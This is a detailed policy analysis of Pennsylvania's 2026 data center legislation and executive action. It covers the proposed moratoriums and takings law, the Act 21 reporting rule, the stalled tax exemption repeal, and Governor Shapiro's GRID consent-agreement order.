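Republican Senator Dawn Keefer, who chairs the Local Government Committee, disagreed. At a meeting on June 30, she said it was "not constitutional" for the state to usurp local powers, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Data center moratoriums backed in GOP-run Senate* (2026). The best support for this view is *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013), in which the state supreme court struck down a law that forced municipalities to allow gas drilling in every zoning district. But three of the four justices in the majority relied on the constitutional right to clean air and pure water, which a halt on construction is more likely to protect than to violate.

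Developers would have a better argument from *Boron Oil* (1971), in which the court warned that a municipality could not constitutionally declare "time out" and stop all development, whatever method it used. The justices repeated the warning in *Naylor* but then invited legislation, which would make little sense if every halt were unconstitutional. Senate Bill 1359 would also stop only one kind of development. The bill's weakness is its lack of safeguards, since an owner with an unusual hardship would have nowhere to apply for relief.

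### What a takings challenge would turn on

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it burdens an owner heavily enough. The leading case on moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2002.

The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a regional plan. Landowners argued that a complete ban on building, even a temporary one, automatically entitled them to compensation. The court disagreed, 6-3, partly because the land would recover value when the ban ended. It held that judges must weigh the owner's economic loss and reasonable expectations when investing, along with the character of the government's action. It also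 suggested that moratoria longer than a year might deserve extra scrutiny.

Muth's halt would last four months longer than the one at Lake Tahoe, but most owners would lose less because they could still build a warehouse or sell the land to a farmer. An investor who bought after February 2026 would also have trouble claiming surprise, because Muth had already announced the bill.

The bill omits the studies described in Muth's memo, which would weaken the state's case. At Lake Tahoe, the agency could point to the plan it was writing. If Pennsylvania's agencies did nothing for three years, a developer could argue that the halt served no planning purpose and only made landowners bear the burden of political indecision. Restoring the studies to the bill would make it easier to defend.

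A developer who won a takings case would normally receive money, not a permit. One successful lawsuit would therefore leave the moratorium in place, though several large awards might persuade the legislature to repeal it.

At the June 30 meeting, Democratic Senator Patty Kim cited Hill County, Texas, which had to reverse a one-year moratorium after a developer sued over it for $100 million (Downard, 2026, *Pa. legislature wrestles with how to handle data center developments*). Her example is a useful warning about the cost of litigation but a poor guide to whether Senate Bill 1359 would survive a court challenge. A Texas county, like a Pennsylvania township, has only the powers its legislature grants, whereas the legislature itself would enact this bill.

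### The bill to let municipalities pause applications

The House had meanwhile voted 201-1 on June 24 to pass House Bill 2496, the optional 180-day local pause that Representative Paul Friel announced in April. Republican Eric Nelson cast the only vote against it. A municipality could use the pause to rewrite its rules. That week the House also passed House Bill 2650, on the governor's standards, and House Bill 2198, which would repeal the sales tax exemption (Hall, 2026, *Pa. House passes data center 'pause' along with Shapiro's plan for 'responsible'*).

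A municipality would adopt the pause by resolution at a public meeting. The pause would date from the public notice of the meeting's agenda, so a developer who saw the item could not avoid the pause by applying before the vote. Applications submitted during the pause would count as received the day after it ended, and the new rules would apply to them.

Food & Water Watch's *PA Senate Committee to Hear Weak Data Center Bill While Communities Call* (2026) points out that municipalities with zoning can already pause data center approvals for six months through a "curative amendment". The municipality declares its own zoning ordinance invalid, for instance because it fails to provide for data centers, and then has 180 days to fix it. The group had helped four municipalities do this, including Hazle Township in Luzerne County and West Whiteland, which lost the quarry case in 1967. Hazle Township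 acted after a county court ruled on a local project, according to Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*.

Houston Harbaugh reaches the same conclusion from the other side. It argues that the existing process already gives municipalities time and requires them to eventually adopt an ordinance that allows data centers somewhere.

The two pauses are the same length, but they work differently. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pa. House passes Friel bill to create 'pause button' on data center* explains that a municipality can use a curative amendment only once every three years, and that a developer can block it by filing first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that starting the process in East Whiteland, another Chester County township, did not affect the data center plan already before officials. Declaring an ordinance invalid is also awkward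 for a township that may soon have to defend it in court.

The more important difference is that House Bill 2496 would change which rules apply to development plans filed during the pause. A township can refuse a building permit if it has already advertised an ordinance that would forbid the building, but according to a footnote in *Naylor*, it cannot refuse a development plan on that basis. The bill would reverse that, which would solve most of the problem Hellam Township had in 1996, when the landowners filed two weeks before its new rules took effect.

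### The Senate committee chooses local pauses

On June 30, the Senate Local Government Committee unanimously approved House Bill 2496 after adopting an amendment. The amendment limited the pause to new land development applications and clarified when a municipality could use the pause again (Pennsylvania Senate Local Government Committee, *Meeting to consider SB 1345 and HB 2496*, 2026).

At the same meeting, the committee voted 10-1 for Senate Bill 1345, sponsored by Republican Jarrett Coleman of Lehigh County. It would let municipalities impose halts of up to 18 months on applications for data centers whose computers alone draw 25 MW or more. The bill includes safeguards of a kind that Senate Bill 1359 lacks: a municipality would have to hold a hearing, explain in writing why it needed the halt, make progress on specific studies and consider hardship waivers.

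Coleman and Walsh, who sponsored a matching House bill, said the halt would cover pending applications as well as new ones, according to PA Environment Daily's *Republican Senate, House Members Introduce Bills To Repeal A.I. Data Center Tax* (2026). The committee's agenda mentions only new applications.

Brown tried to replace the whole text of Coleman's bill with Muth's. The amendment failed, 2-9, with members of both parties opposed. Kim thought three years was too long, and Keefer wanted to leave the decision to local officials.

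| | Senate Bill 1359 | Senate Bill 1345 | House Bill 2496 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would impose the halt | The legislature, statewide | A municipality, by ordinance | A municipality, by resolution |
| Length | 36 months | Up to 18 months | Up to 180 days |
| Data centers covered | 20 MW or more, or 1 MW in small utilities' territory | 25 MW or more of computing equipment | Any size |
| Effect on state permits | Agencies could not issue them | None | None |

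The vote on Brown's amendment suggests that Friel's bill was not what held up Muth's, although Ginny Marcille-Kerslake of Food & Water Watch complained that it was only "pausing" movement on Muth's bill. Nine of the committee's 11 members opposed the statewide halt in that vote, and they would have had the same objections without Friel's bill.

Senate leaders, however, were becoming more open to local pauses. In May, Senate Majority Leader Joe Pittman said he had no plans to move data center bills. By July he was willing to review moratorium proposals, especially those that gave local governments authority, according to Broadband Breakfast. On July 11 the Senate Rules Committee approved Coleman's bill, 13-4.

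### A 300 MW project under each halt

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW data center in PPL's territory. The township has approved the zoning, but DEP is still reviewing the stormwater and air permit applications.

If Senate Bill 1359 took effect on January 1, 2027, DEP could not issue either permit before January 1, 2030, even if its staff had found nothing wrong with the applications. PPL could not get approval for a transmission line that only the data center needed. The township could not issue a building permit. The developer would keep its zoning approval but could not use it.

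The delay could last longer than three years. Once a municipality approves a development plan, the planning code generally protects the project from later zoning changes for five years. If the developer had that approval by the end of 2026, the halt would use up three of the five years. Another year of DEP review would leave the developer about a year to build under that protection.

Under House Bill 2496, the outcome would depend on whether the developer had already filed its detailed land development plan, which often comes after zoning approval. If it had, the Senate's amendment would protect the plan from the pause. If not, the township could hold a new plan for up to 180 days and then apply stricter rules on noise or setbacks. DEP could keep working on its permits in either case, so the pause might not delay the developer much.

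A takings claim against Senate Bill 1359 would be difficult, and the developer in this example would probably lose. Suppose it paid $40 million for land that would be worth $25 million as a warehouse site. Interest at 8% would cost $3.2 million a year, or $9.6 million over the halt, which is 24% of the purchase price. The U.S. Supreme Court has upheld zoning that cut the value of land by about 75%. The developer could add its spending on design and equipment, and the zoning approval would help show that it reasonably expected to build. But it never had the DEP permits it needed, and it could build or sell when the halt ended.

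### New York's one-year halt

New York adopted a shorter moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which stopped state permits for data centers above a set size for up to one year. McGuireWoods describes it as the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Hochul tied the halt to new standards for location, energy and the environment, which state agencies were to finish while it lasted.

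If the 300 MW project were in New York and above the order's size limit, it could wait up to a year for its state permits, compared with three years under Muth's bill. Local officials could keep reviewing it because the order applies to state permitting. The shorter halt and the work on standards would help New York defend itself against a takings claim.

An executive order has a legal weakness that Senate Bill 1359 would avoid. A governor must work within existing law, and a developer could argue that the law obliges an agency to decide on a complete application. A legislature can change that law. Shapiro's August order required developers to obtain local approval before DEP would issue a permit, but it did not impose a halt like Hochul's. Both governors could act without a vote, while Muth needed 26 votes in the Senate before the House could consider her bill.

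## The July 2026 budget: reporting becomes law and the other bills stall

On July 12, 2026, Governor Shapiro signed a $50.8 billion state budget with one new rule for data centers. Those with a peak demand above 10 MW must report their energy and water use to DEP every year. Legislators left the sales tax exemption in place and enacted none of the House's bills on electricity costs, water withdrawals, zoning or local pauses.

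Shapiro, Senate Majority Leader Joe Pittman and House Majority Leader Matt Bradford, a Democrat, had negotiated the package in private. Karbal, Scolnick and colleagues (2026) reported in *Pa. lawmakers hold weekend session to advance $50.8 billion spending plan* that details were still coming out after 9:30 on Saturday night. Shapiro had signed all 600-odd pages by 6:15 the next evening, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here's what's in — and not in — Pennsylvania's $50.8 billion state budget* (2026).

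### The reporting rule in Act 21

A Pennsylvania budget consists of a spending bill and several "code bills", which tell state agencies how to carry out the budget and often contain unrelated policies. The reporting rule is in a code bill, Senate Bill 146, which amended the Fiscal Code and became Act 21 of 2026.

LegiScan's *PA SB146* shows that the leaders moved so quickly by reusing a bill the Senate had already passed 49-0 in March 2025. The House Appropriations Committee amended it on July 11, 2026. The next day the House passed it 188-14 and the Senate accepted the changes 46-4. According to its title, the act puts the reporting rule in Article XVIII-B of the Fiscal Code, which covers electricity load forecasts.

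House Bill 2150, the reporting bill that the House passed in April, never became law, although Act 21 contains much of the same policy. The bill went to the Senate Environmental Resources and Energy Committee on April 23, according to FastDemocracy, and is still pending there.

| | House Bill 2150, as the House passed it | Act 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 10 MW or more | More than 10 MW |
| First reports due | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |
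| Main contents | Energy and water use by month and source, efficiency measures, next year's forecast | Yearly energy and water use, average hourly energy use at peak load, next year's energy forecast, steps to generate cleaner power or reduce strain on the grid |
| Penalty for not reporting | $10,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| State publication | Annual DEP report on trends | Annual DEP report on combined trends, environmental effects and possible remedies |

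Democrats disagree about how much of House Bill 2150 survived. Representative Liz Hanbidge, in a newsletter from PA House, called the enacted part "very limited". Representative Elizabeth Fiedler, who chairs the House Energy Committee, counted it among three of her committee's bills that made it into the package, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats. The deadline and fine are the same and the threshold is nearly the same, which supports Fiedler's view. But ESG Dive, which quotes the new law at length, mentions yearly totals and no monthly figures. If the monthly figures are gone, the reports won't show the summer peak in water use.

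Accounts also differ on what the public will see. ESG Dive quotes a requirement that DEP publish "aggregate" trends, which would combine all the sites. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that the public would have access to the companies' own reports, and Karbal and colleagues expected DEP to post the information on its website. The law could provide for both, but only the companies' reports would help people living near a particular site.

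### Ten megawatts at peak

Some news reports got the threshold wrong. Huangpu wrote that the rule covers data centers "using more than 10 MW of electricity annually", but a megawatt is already a rate, so the phrase has no clear meaning. *State keeps tabs on data centers* (Swift, 2026) refers to a "peak capacity" above 10 MW, and *State Budget Analysis* (Quinn, 2026), a summary for the Sierra Club, refers to peak demand.

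A data center that peaked at just over 10 MW and averaged 80% of that would use about 70,000 megawatt-hours a year. A threshold of 10 megawatt-hours a year would cover a building that used slightly less electricity than an average household.

Environmental advocates told Huangpu that the rule would cover most of the data centers planned for the state.

### Demand forecasts and double counting

The same article of the Fiscal Code has the PUC check the demand forecasts that utilities send to PJM, which uses them to decide how much capacity to buy.

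Suppose a developer asks PPL and an Ohio utility for 300 MW each but intends to build only one data center. If both utilities include the project in their forecasts, PJM will plan for 600 MW when it needs 300. At the December 2025 auction price of $333.44 per megawatt per day, capacity for the unbuilt data center would cost about $36.5 million a year. The extra demand could also raise the price of everyone else's capacity unless a price cap prevented it.

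Most of the PUC's forecast review was already law when several reports in July described it as new. Justia's *Act 45* (2025) reproduces the Fiscal Code changes that Shapiro signed on November 12, 2025. They include a passage ESG Dive quoted from the July budget about the lack of transparency in what utilities send PJM. The July act's title lists the energy and water reports and a rule on transmission technology as additions to that article of the Fiscal Code, but no change to the forecast review.

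The 2025 law requires the PUC to audit the requests utilities receive from large customers so that forecasts include only projects that are highly likely to be developed. The PUC can consider how much money a developer has committed. The PUC and the state's advocates for consumers and small businesses can read confidential contracts between utilities and those customers. The PUC must also work with PJM and other states to prevent double counting, and report to the legislature by June 30 each year.

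News reports also said that PJM would now have to share its forecasting information with the PUC. The 2025 law requires utilities, which the PUC already regulates, to hand over documents. Pennsylvania would have more trouble imposing that requirement on PJM, which is under federal supervision.

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission had finished its first review shortly before the budget passed. Its *Electricity Load Forecast Accountability Annual Report* (2026) found that the state's utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 15,619 MW by 2030. That is roughly half of their combined 2024 peak of 30,323 MW, which adds up each utility's highest demand even if the peaks came on different days. PJM cut the utilities' growth figure to 6,123 MW.

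So PJM was already cutting the forecasts heavily before using them. That should reassure customers somewhat, but even under the lower figure, the state's peak demand would rise by a fifth in six years. And if PJM cuts too much, by dismissing projects that developers go on to build, the region could run short of power.

The PUC found no evidence that Pennsylvania utilities had counted the same "firm" data center twice. Firm projects have signed contracts with binding commitments, and only PPL and PECO had any in their 20-year forecasts. The finding therefore leaves out the projects most likely to be duplicates, because a developer is most likely to approach several utilities before it signs a contract. Some of those utilities may be in other states, and the PUC plans to work with PJM and other states' regulators to look for duplicates across state lines.

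The commission also found that utilities used different methods to estimate how quickly a new site would reach full demand and how much of its reserved power it would use. They also differed on whether to count customers without contracts. The commission suggested that utilities consider reporting only firm projects to PJM. That would remove most of the speculation from the forecasts but also leave out real projects whose developers had not yet signed contracts.

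The PUC could not yet judge the accuracy of the forecasts for firm data centers. It says it needs several years of forecasts to compare with actual demand, and PJM began showing the effect of data centers on its long-term forecast only in 2023. The new annual reports could help, since data centers will have to disclose their recent use and their forecast for the next year. This may be the reports' most valuable use, even if residents never see the figures for individual sites.

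### Two repeal bills and no repeal

On June 25, the House voted 197-5 for House Bill 2198, which would repeal the sales tax exemption for data center equipment. Its sponsor, Democratic Representative Greg Vitali, argued that the state no longer needed to attract an industry it was trying to slow down, Hall reported. That afternoon, the Senate voted 44-6 for its own repeal as part of House Bill 1667.

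The six senators who voted no told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they also wanted to end the exemption but objected to other parts of the bill (*Pa. state lawmakers found common ground on this data center policy*, 2026). All but five members of the legislature had therefore voted for repeal or said they supported it, but the exemption stayed in place.

The Shapiro administration expected the exemption to cost about $2 billion by mid-2031, according to *Data center tax break created to boost economy, add jobs in Pa* (Huangpu and Caruso, 2026). City & State PA (2026) put the cost for the 2026-27 budget year at $188.4 million. Hanbidge's newsletter gives a much smaller loss of $235 million by 2030, while Hall reports that the state expects to lose $517 million in that year alone. Hanbidge's figure may come from an older estimate.

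The two repeal bills were very different. House Bill 2198 would only end the exemption. LegiScan's *PA HB1667* shows that the other bill began as a House tax measure, which the House passed in September 2025 and the Senate then expanded. According to Senator Joe Pittman's *PA Senate Votes for Historic Tax Cuts*, the Senate's version would also:

- end the state's gross receipts tax on electric bills, saving customers more than $1.7 billion in the first year
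- suspend sales tax on school supplies for two weeks each August
- add $25 million to a tax credit program that funds scholarships, including for private schools

Ending the tax on electric bills would cost the state about nine times what it could recover in 2026-27 by taxing data center equipment, according to the Senate Republicans' own figure. Pennsylvania already had a multibillion-dollar gap between its regular spending and revenue, so House Democrats had good reason not to pass the Senate's bill unchanged. Senate Republicans could have sent House Bill 2198 to the governor with a single floor vote, but they would have given up a popular repeal they could use to bargain for their other tax cuts.

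Shapiro might not have signed the repeal. He wanted to keep the tax exemption for developers who met his standards. The House had passed his plan, House Bill 2650, the day before it voted to repeal the exemption the plan depended on. Republican Representative Craig Williams compared this to Lucy pulling the football away from Charlie Brown. Asked in July whether he would sign a repeal, Shapiro told reporters, "I am not going to get into hypotheticals."

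The PA Chamber and the Pittsburgh Building Trades Council lobbied to keep the exemption. In a June memo quoted by the Inquirer, the chamber warned that investors would see a state "willing to change the rules after the fact". The complaint is fair for the 12 projects that were receiving the exemption in February, since their owners may have counted on it, but it is a weak reason to offer the exemption to projects that have not yet bought equipment.

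The House and Senate never agreed on a tax code bill, the usual place for a repeal. But the leaders could have put a repeal in the Fiscal Code, which they used to change the rules for local sales taxes in Philadelphia and Allegheny County.

Senator Katie Muth, one of four senators who had opposed the exemption in 2021, thought many of her colleagues had voted to repeal it "for show, so everybody can send out mailers". Every House seat and half the Senate seats were up for election in November. Her explanation is plausible, though each chamber also had its own reasons to reject the other's bill.

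### Opportunity zones and local pauses

Another measure that never reached Shapiro would have kept data center developers out of a program that gives tax breaks for investing in "opportunity zones." Huangpu lists it among the bills that had recently passed either the House or the Senate. Like the sales tax repeal, it would have made data centers more expensive to build without regulating how they operate. The final budget created several new zones under one such state program, Keystone Opportunity Expansion Zones, including one for Philadelphia's Navy Yard.

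Senator Jarrett Coleman's bill for local halts, Senate Bill 1345, got further. It cleared the Senate Rules Committee, but the full Senate left for the summer without voting on it. According to Karbal and colleagues, the committee had added an exception for data centers at the site of a power plant that had agreed to supply them.

PA Chamber's *2026-27 State Budget Rundown* (2026), in which the Chamber takes credit for suggesting the change, describes a broader exception for projects with "power purchase agreements". A company can sign such an agreement with a power plant hundreds of miles away, so if the exception covered those contracts, many large developers could avoid a local halt. Even the narrower version would exempt some of the largest campuses, which plan to build their own gas plants.

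One energy measure did pass. Utilities that apply to build or upgrade a transmission line must now consider whether newer technology, such as better conductors, could let their existing lines carry more power. The House had unanimously passed this as House Bill 2223, but Quinn writes that it became part of a trade for looser standards on plugging old oil and gas wells. If that bill needed a trade, Democrats would presumably have had to concede much more to pass one like House Bill 1834, which almost every House Republican had opposed.

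### Pittman and Bradford blame each other

Pittman had been skeptical of the House's approach since spring. In May he told Huangpu that he did not "think we should be looking at individual bills right now" and wanted to consider data centers "holistically". He hoped developers would be open with their host towns and bring new power to the grid, but he was "not entirely sure" that legislation could make them do so. By June he was willing to discuss the sales tax exemption and told Spotlight PA (2026) that there were "concerns" about it. After the budget passed, he described the reporting rule as a step toward transparency and said Senate Republicans were open to letting local governments decide on moratoriums. He blamed Democrats for the failed repeal, saying they had "shredded" the Senate's bill into "something that nobody could recognize".

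Bradford blamed Pittman, saying he was "unbelievably disappointed" that the Republican leader had "no interest in doing anything on data centers". Bradford was proud of the series of bills the House had passed. He told the Pennsylvania Cable Network, a public affairs channel, that Democrats were willing to have "a comprehensive discussion" but "desperately" needed the Senate to work with them. Beth Rementer, a spokesperson for House Democrats, said the Senate could still vote on the House's bills outside the budget talks. Shapiro's office also blamed Senate Republicans, who had not voted on his plan.

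Bradford is right that the Senate held most of the unfinished bills. Hanbidge's newsletter lists nine that the House had passed and the Senate had not, including House Bill 2359, which would ban nondisclosure agreements between data center companies and municipalities. But Pittman's caucus had voted for the reporting rule and a repeal of the exemption, so the claim that he had no interest in doing anything is exaggerated.

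Pittman's complaint about the repeal is harder to assess. LegiScan's history of House Bill 1667 ends on June 26, when the bill went to the House Rules Committee, and does not show the changes he described. Pittman repeated the charge in an August statement on his website and said work was under way on other data center legislation.

### How environmental groups judged the rule

Most environmental groups welcomed the reporting rule but thought it did far too little. Quinn wrote that it was "not meaningful or comprehensive data center oversight," and noted that the budget included no protections for electricity customers and no broader environmental requirements. Tom Schuster, also of the Sierra Club, told Huangpu that "half-measures and reporting requirements are not a substitute for real policy."

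The Chesapeake Bay Foundation, which works on water pollution in the bay's watershed, also found the data center requirements inadequate (Johnson and Campbell, 2026, *Good and Bad News for Clean Water in Pennsylvania*). Evergreen Action, a climate group, was somewhat more positive. Its regional director, Eric Miller, said he was "pleased to see progress" but accused Senate Republicans of giving energy costs a low priority (Evergreen Action, 2026, *Pennsylvania Passes Budget, But Leaves Key Energy Affordability and Data Center Reforms*).

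Muth voted against the Fiscal Code bill partly because it set no noise limits for data centers and no minimum distance from homes. Those rules would have addressed residents' complaints more directly than an annual report. The repeal that nearly every legislator supported would not have satisfied Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania, who called it "the bare minimum". She told Huangpu that her group wanted clean energy and protection for the environment and consumers, and that "repealing a sales tax does none of that."

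## The governor's standards: voluntary in May, tied to permits in August

On August 18, 2026, without waiting for the legislature to take up data centers again after the July budget, Governor Shapiro signed Executive Order 2026-05, which changed how DEP handles permits for sites with a peak demand above 25 MW. The order relies on the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) requirements, a set of conditions for developers that he had promoted since February. A developer can refuse them and still get its permits, though more slowly and without a valuable tax break. The order's text therefore does not support Shapiro's claim at the signing, reported by Power Magazine, that "these are not voluntary standards" and are "legally-binding requirements to operate here in the Commonwealth".

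### From a budget speech to a certificate

Shapiro announced GRID in his budget address on February 3. It was then a short list of principles, and projects that met them would get streamlined permitting and access to state incentives, according to the law firm Babst Calland (2026). Two activist groups, Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA (2026), later alleged in an open letter that the state's economic development secretary had emailed Amazon on the morning of the address to say not to worry, because GRID would be voluntary.

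The administration published the full version on May 27. Under Pennsylvania DCED's *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, a developer would send two state offices its plans for energy, community outreach, local benefits and the environment. If the offices approved the plans, the project would receive a GRID certificate and keep it by filing annual reports. The certificate was meant to give the project access to fast-track permitting and the sales tax exemption on computer equipment.

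Only the permitting half of the standards could start at once. In the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Releases Full Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, the administration called on the legislature to amend the tax law so that developers would need certification to claim the exemption. John Quigley, who ran DEP under Governor Wolf, wrote in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Data Center Regulation (Or Not) in Pennsylvania* that without that law, a developer's only reason to comply was to get state permits faster, and it had no reason to keep complying once it had them.

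House Bill 2650 would write the governor's GRID standards into law. Representative Joe Webster, who also wrote the water review bill, sponsored it, and the House passed it 134-68 on June 24, according to *Data Center Moratorium, Framework Bills Voted Out Of PA House* (2026). Democrats held 102 seats, so at least 32 Republicans voted for it. The bill would replace the open tax exemption with one for GRID-certified projects, which would have to prove compliance every year. Two Democratic senators, John Kane and Steve Santarsiero, planned a matching bill, according to *Legislation to Codify Governor Shapiro's GRID Standards into Law Passes House*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office.

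Even House Bill 2650 would bind only developers who wanted the state's help. A company willing to pay sales tax and wait the usual time for permits from the Department of Environmental Protection could ignore it. The Senate did not vote on the bill, and Shapiro said at the August signing that this left him "no other option" but to act alone.

### What the GRID requirements ask for

The August order replaced the certificate with a contract called a consent order and agreement, which DEP can enforce like one of its own orders. DEP released a 33-page template the same day. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) describes the template's terms in detail, most of which follow the May standards.

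| | Standards of May 27 | Template agreement of August 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | New or additional capacity to meet the site's demand, in the same part of PJM's grid | Capacity for full peak demand and energy for a full year's use, from the same part of the grid or with proof of firm delivery |
| Costs | All grid and service costs that the site causes | Same |
| Clean firm energy | 10% from 2027, 14.5% from 2030, 32% from 2035 | Same, with the option to pay instead |
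| Jobs | 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages, and 50 permanent jobs within four years at 125% of the state's average wage | Same |
| Disclosure | The occupant's name, peak demand, water use and source, size, and energy sources | Annual reports, public meetings, and at least three air monitors with public data |
| Community benefits | Good-faith talks about an agreement | The developer must offer an agreement to the municipality and county |
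| Backup power | Batteries preferred, or generators with strict or added emissions controls | Batteries, or generators that match the strictest federal tier |
| Penalties | Loss of the certificate and possibly of past tax benefits | Daily fines and loss of the preferred permitting route |

The power supply requirement helps other customers the most because it addresses the price of capacity, which House Bill 1834 largely did not. A site that adds 300 MW of demand puts much less pressure on that price if it also brings 300 MW of new supply to the same area.

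It is also the hardest requirement to meet, because every developer that signs will be looking for the same scarce supply. PJM's latest auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, ended at a capped price of $325 per megawatt per day and fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed.

The clean energy requirement may turn out to be weaker than its percentages suggest, because a developer can pay instead of complying. Lawyers also disagree about what qualifies. Bockis, Dixon and Witmer, in *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*, describe "clean firm" energy as renewable power or battery storage. *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order* (2026), by PennFuture and the nonprofit law firm Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services, lists nuclear, hydroelectric and geothermal power, and fossil fuels with carbon capture. The difference would matter to a campus next to a nuclear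 plant, because the plant's power might count only under the second definition.

The job requirements are easier to meet. Quigley called the number of permanent jobs "paltry" and the construction standards meaningless, since any data center needs many construction workers. The template's payroll floor of $1.5 million a year works out to $30,000 for each of 50 employees. That is far below 125% of the average wage, so the floor adds nothing as long as the 50 jobs exist. Developers must also invest $250 million, a small sum for a campus that costs billions.

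The August version is firmer on community benefits. Quigley had complained that the May standards required only "good faith discussions" and no money for local priorities. Under the template, a developer must offer an agreement covering noise, lighting, traffic, emergency services and financial contributions. But the template sets no minimum payment, so a town with little leverage may get a small one.

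The May standards also required a developer to name the company that would occupy the site, which most of the state's speculative projects could not do. The template extends the agreement's duties to current and future tenants, so they still apply if the developer hands the building to someone else. The inclusion of future tenants also suggests that a developer can sign before finding one.

### Whether a developer has to sign

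Paragraph 1(a) of the order causes much of the confusion. It refers to an agreement that developers of any data center above 25 MW "must execute", but only "for the review process described in Paragraph 1(b)". Paragraph 1(c) sets out a separate process for an applicant that "has not executed" one. Signing is therefore optional, but the GRID requirements are legally binding on developers who sign.

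The Pennsylvania Governor's Office announcement is unclear about whose applications DEP will review. It opens by saying that DEP will review applications only from developers who have made a binding commitment, but later describes what happens to developers who have not. *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (Aton and Marshall, 2026) reported the stricter version. *Pennsylvania dangles permitting carrot for data centers that bring their own power* (Howland, 2026) was more accurate, describing preferential treatment for developers who commit to the standards.

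Developers on both routes need local zoning and land development approvals before DEP will issue a permit. They must also show that the project is consistent with the local comprehensive plan, which sets out a municipality's long-term goals for growth. The routes differ in when DEP starts work and whether it can issue permits one at a time.

### One project on each route

Suppose a developer plans a 300 MW data center that needs a stormwater permit and an air permit. The township takes 12 months to approve the project. DEP needs six months to review the stormwater application and 10 to review the air application. Negotiating a consent agreement takes two months.

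| Month | If the developer signs | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Signs the agreement and files both applications | Waits for the township |
| 8 | DEP finishes the stormwater review | Still waiting |
| 12 | The township approves, DEP finishes the air review and issues both permits | The township approves and DEP starts both reviews |
| 18 | Under construction | DEP finishes the stormwater review but cannot issue the permit |
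| 22 | Under construction | DEP finishes the air review and issues both permits |

Refusing delays this developer by 10 months. If the township took only nine months, a developer who signed could get the stormwater permit then and start grading the land while DEP finished the air review. A developer who refused would have to wait until DEP had reviewed all of its applications before getting any permit.

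A developer who refuses must also have any necessary authorization for water withdrawals or wastewater discharges before DEP begins its review. DEP itself issues many discharge permits, so the order, read literally, would stop DEP from reviewing an application for one of those permits until the developer had it. DEP would presumably handle that application first, but the order does not provide for this.

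Fair Shake and PennFuture estimate that delay costs developers millions of dollars a day in lost revenue. Even at $1 million a day, a 10-month delay would cost about $300 million. A developer who refused the governor's standards would also lose the sales tax exemption, worth another $300 million if the building held $5 billion of servers.

But a developer who signs has to find 300 MW of new capacity. At an illustrative $2,500 per kilowatt, a power plant of that size would cost $750 million. The developer would have to pay for power anyway, though, and could use or sell the plant's power, so signing would add much less than $750 million to its costs. For a large technology company with a real project, signing looks like the better deal.

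The order puts the least financial pressure on the developers Shapiro most wanted to discourage, speculators who want to collect permits and sell the site. A speculator will never buy the servers, loses no income while it waits and may not know how much power the eventual owner will need. It could refuse to sign an agreement, take the slower route and leave the buyer to sign one when applying for the tax exemption.

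A developer who signs also risks large fines. Morgan Lewis says the template proposes $25,000 to $100,000 per megawatt per day for breaking the main energy commitments, and $25,000 a day for other violations. For a 300 MW site, the energy fines would be $7.5 million to $30 million a day. Bockis and colleagues give the range as $25,000 to $100,000 a day, without multiplying by megawatts, as do Fair Shake and PennFuture. That would be 1/300 as much for this site. The amounts are negotiable in each agreement, and few developers would accept the per-megawatt fines.

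### Projects already under way

The order covers applications filed after August 18. If a developer filed for a stormwater permit in July and an air permit in September, only the air permit falls under the new rules. Bockis and colleagues warn that many pending projects will be in this position, because large sites need several permits and developers rarely apply for them all at once.

The template has an addendum with different energy terms for projects that had both applied for a DEP permit and signed a binding contract for electric service or transmission by August 18. Developers who planned around the old rules have a fair claim to some relief. But these projects are also the most likely to open and use power, so the requirement to bring new power could end up weakest for them.

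### Secrecy, tax breaks and reports

All data center projects lost their places in the Fast Track program, including Amazon's campus in Falls Township. The company plans 280 gas-fired generators and three diesel ones there, according to Quigley. Better Path Coalition and No False Climate Solutions PA asked why the order does not mention SPEED, another state program for faster permits. The legislature created SPEED, so Shapiro could not abolish it by himself.

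The order also bans nondisclosure agreements about data centers, but only for agencies under the governor. DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Executive Order establishes state compliance framework for data center development* (2026) notes that the order does not address agreements with local governments. Those agreements keep residents from learning who is behind a proposal in their town. The House bill to ban them was still pending in the Senate.

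The tax provision is broader than the permit rules because it has no 25 MW threshold. The Department of Revenue updated its guidelines within days, and Morgan Lewis reports that every application for the tax exemption must now include a signed consent agreement. A 15 MW data center can therefore get its permits under the old process, but if it wants the exemption, it must accept terms drafted for much larger sites. The order does not expressly protect the 14 locations that already held certificates, though it directs the new condition at applicants rather than existing holders.

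DEP published a map of proposed projects and their permits, and the administration opened a website where residents could send complaints. Fair Shake and PennFuture advise residents to watch the map because permit comment periods typically last only 30 to 90 days.

The Pennsylvania Governor's Office specifies more detail for the annual reports that data centers must file from July 2027 than press accounts of the July law had mentioned. Operators must break down their energy, natural gas and water use by month, and name the parent company and any public water system that supplies the site. An operator might argue that a governor cannot add to what the law requires. Fair Shake and PennFuture say the order leaves open whether the public will see the reports.

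Shapiro also told DEP to examine whether the state needs new rules for backup generators. Regulators may judge each generator acceptable on its own without considering the combined effect of dozens running at one site. A new regulation could apply to every data center, including those whose owners refuse GRID, but it would have to go through public comment first.

### Asking the PUC to act

The governor has no power to set electricity rates or decide whom a utility disconnects, so the order directs Mark Szybist, his special counsel for energy affordability, to press the PUC, an independent agency, for new rules.

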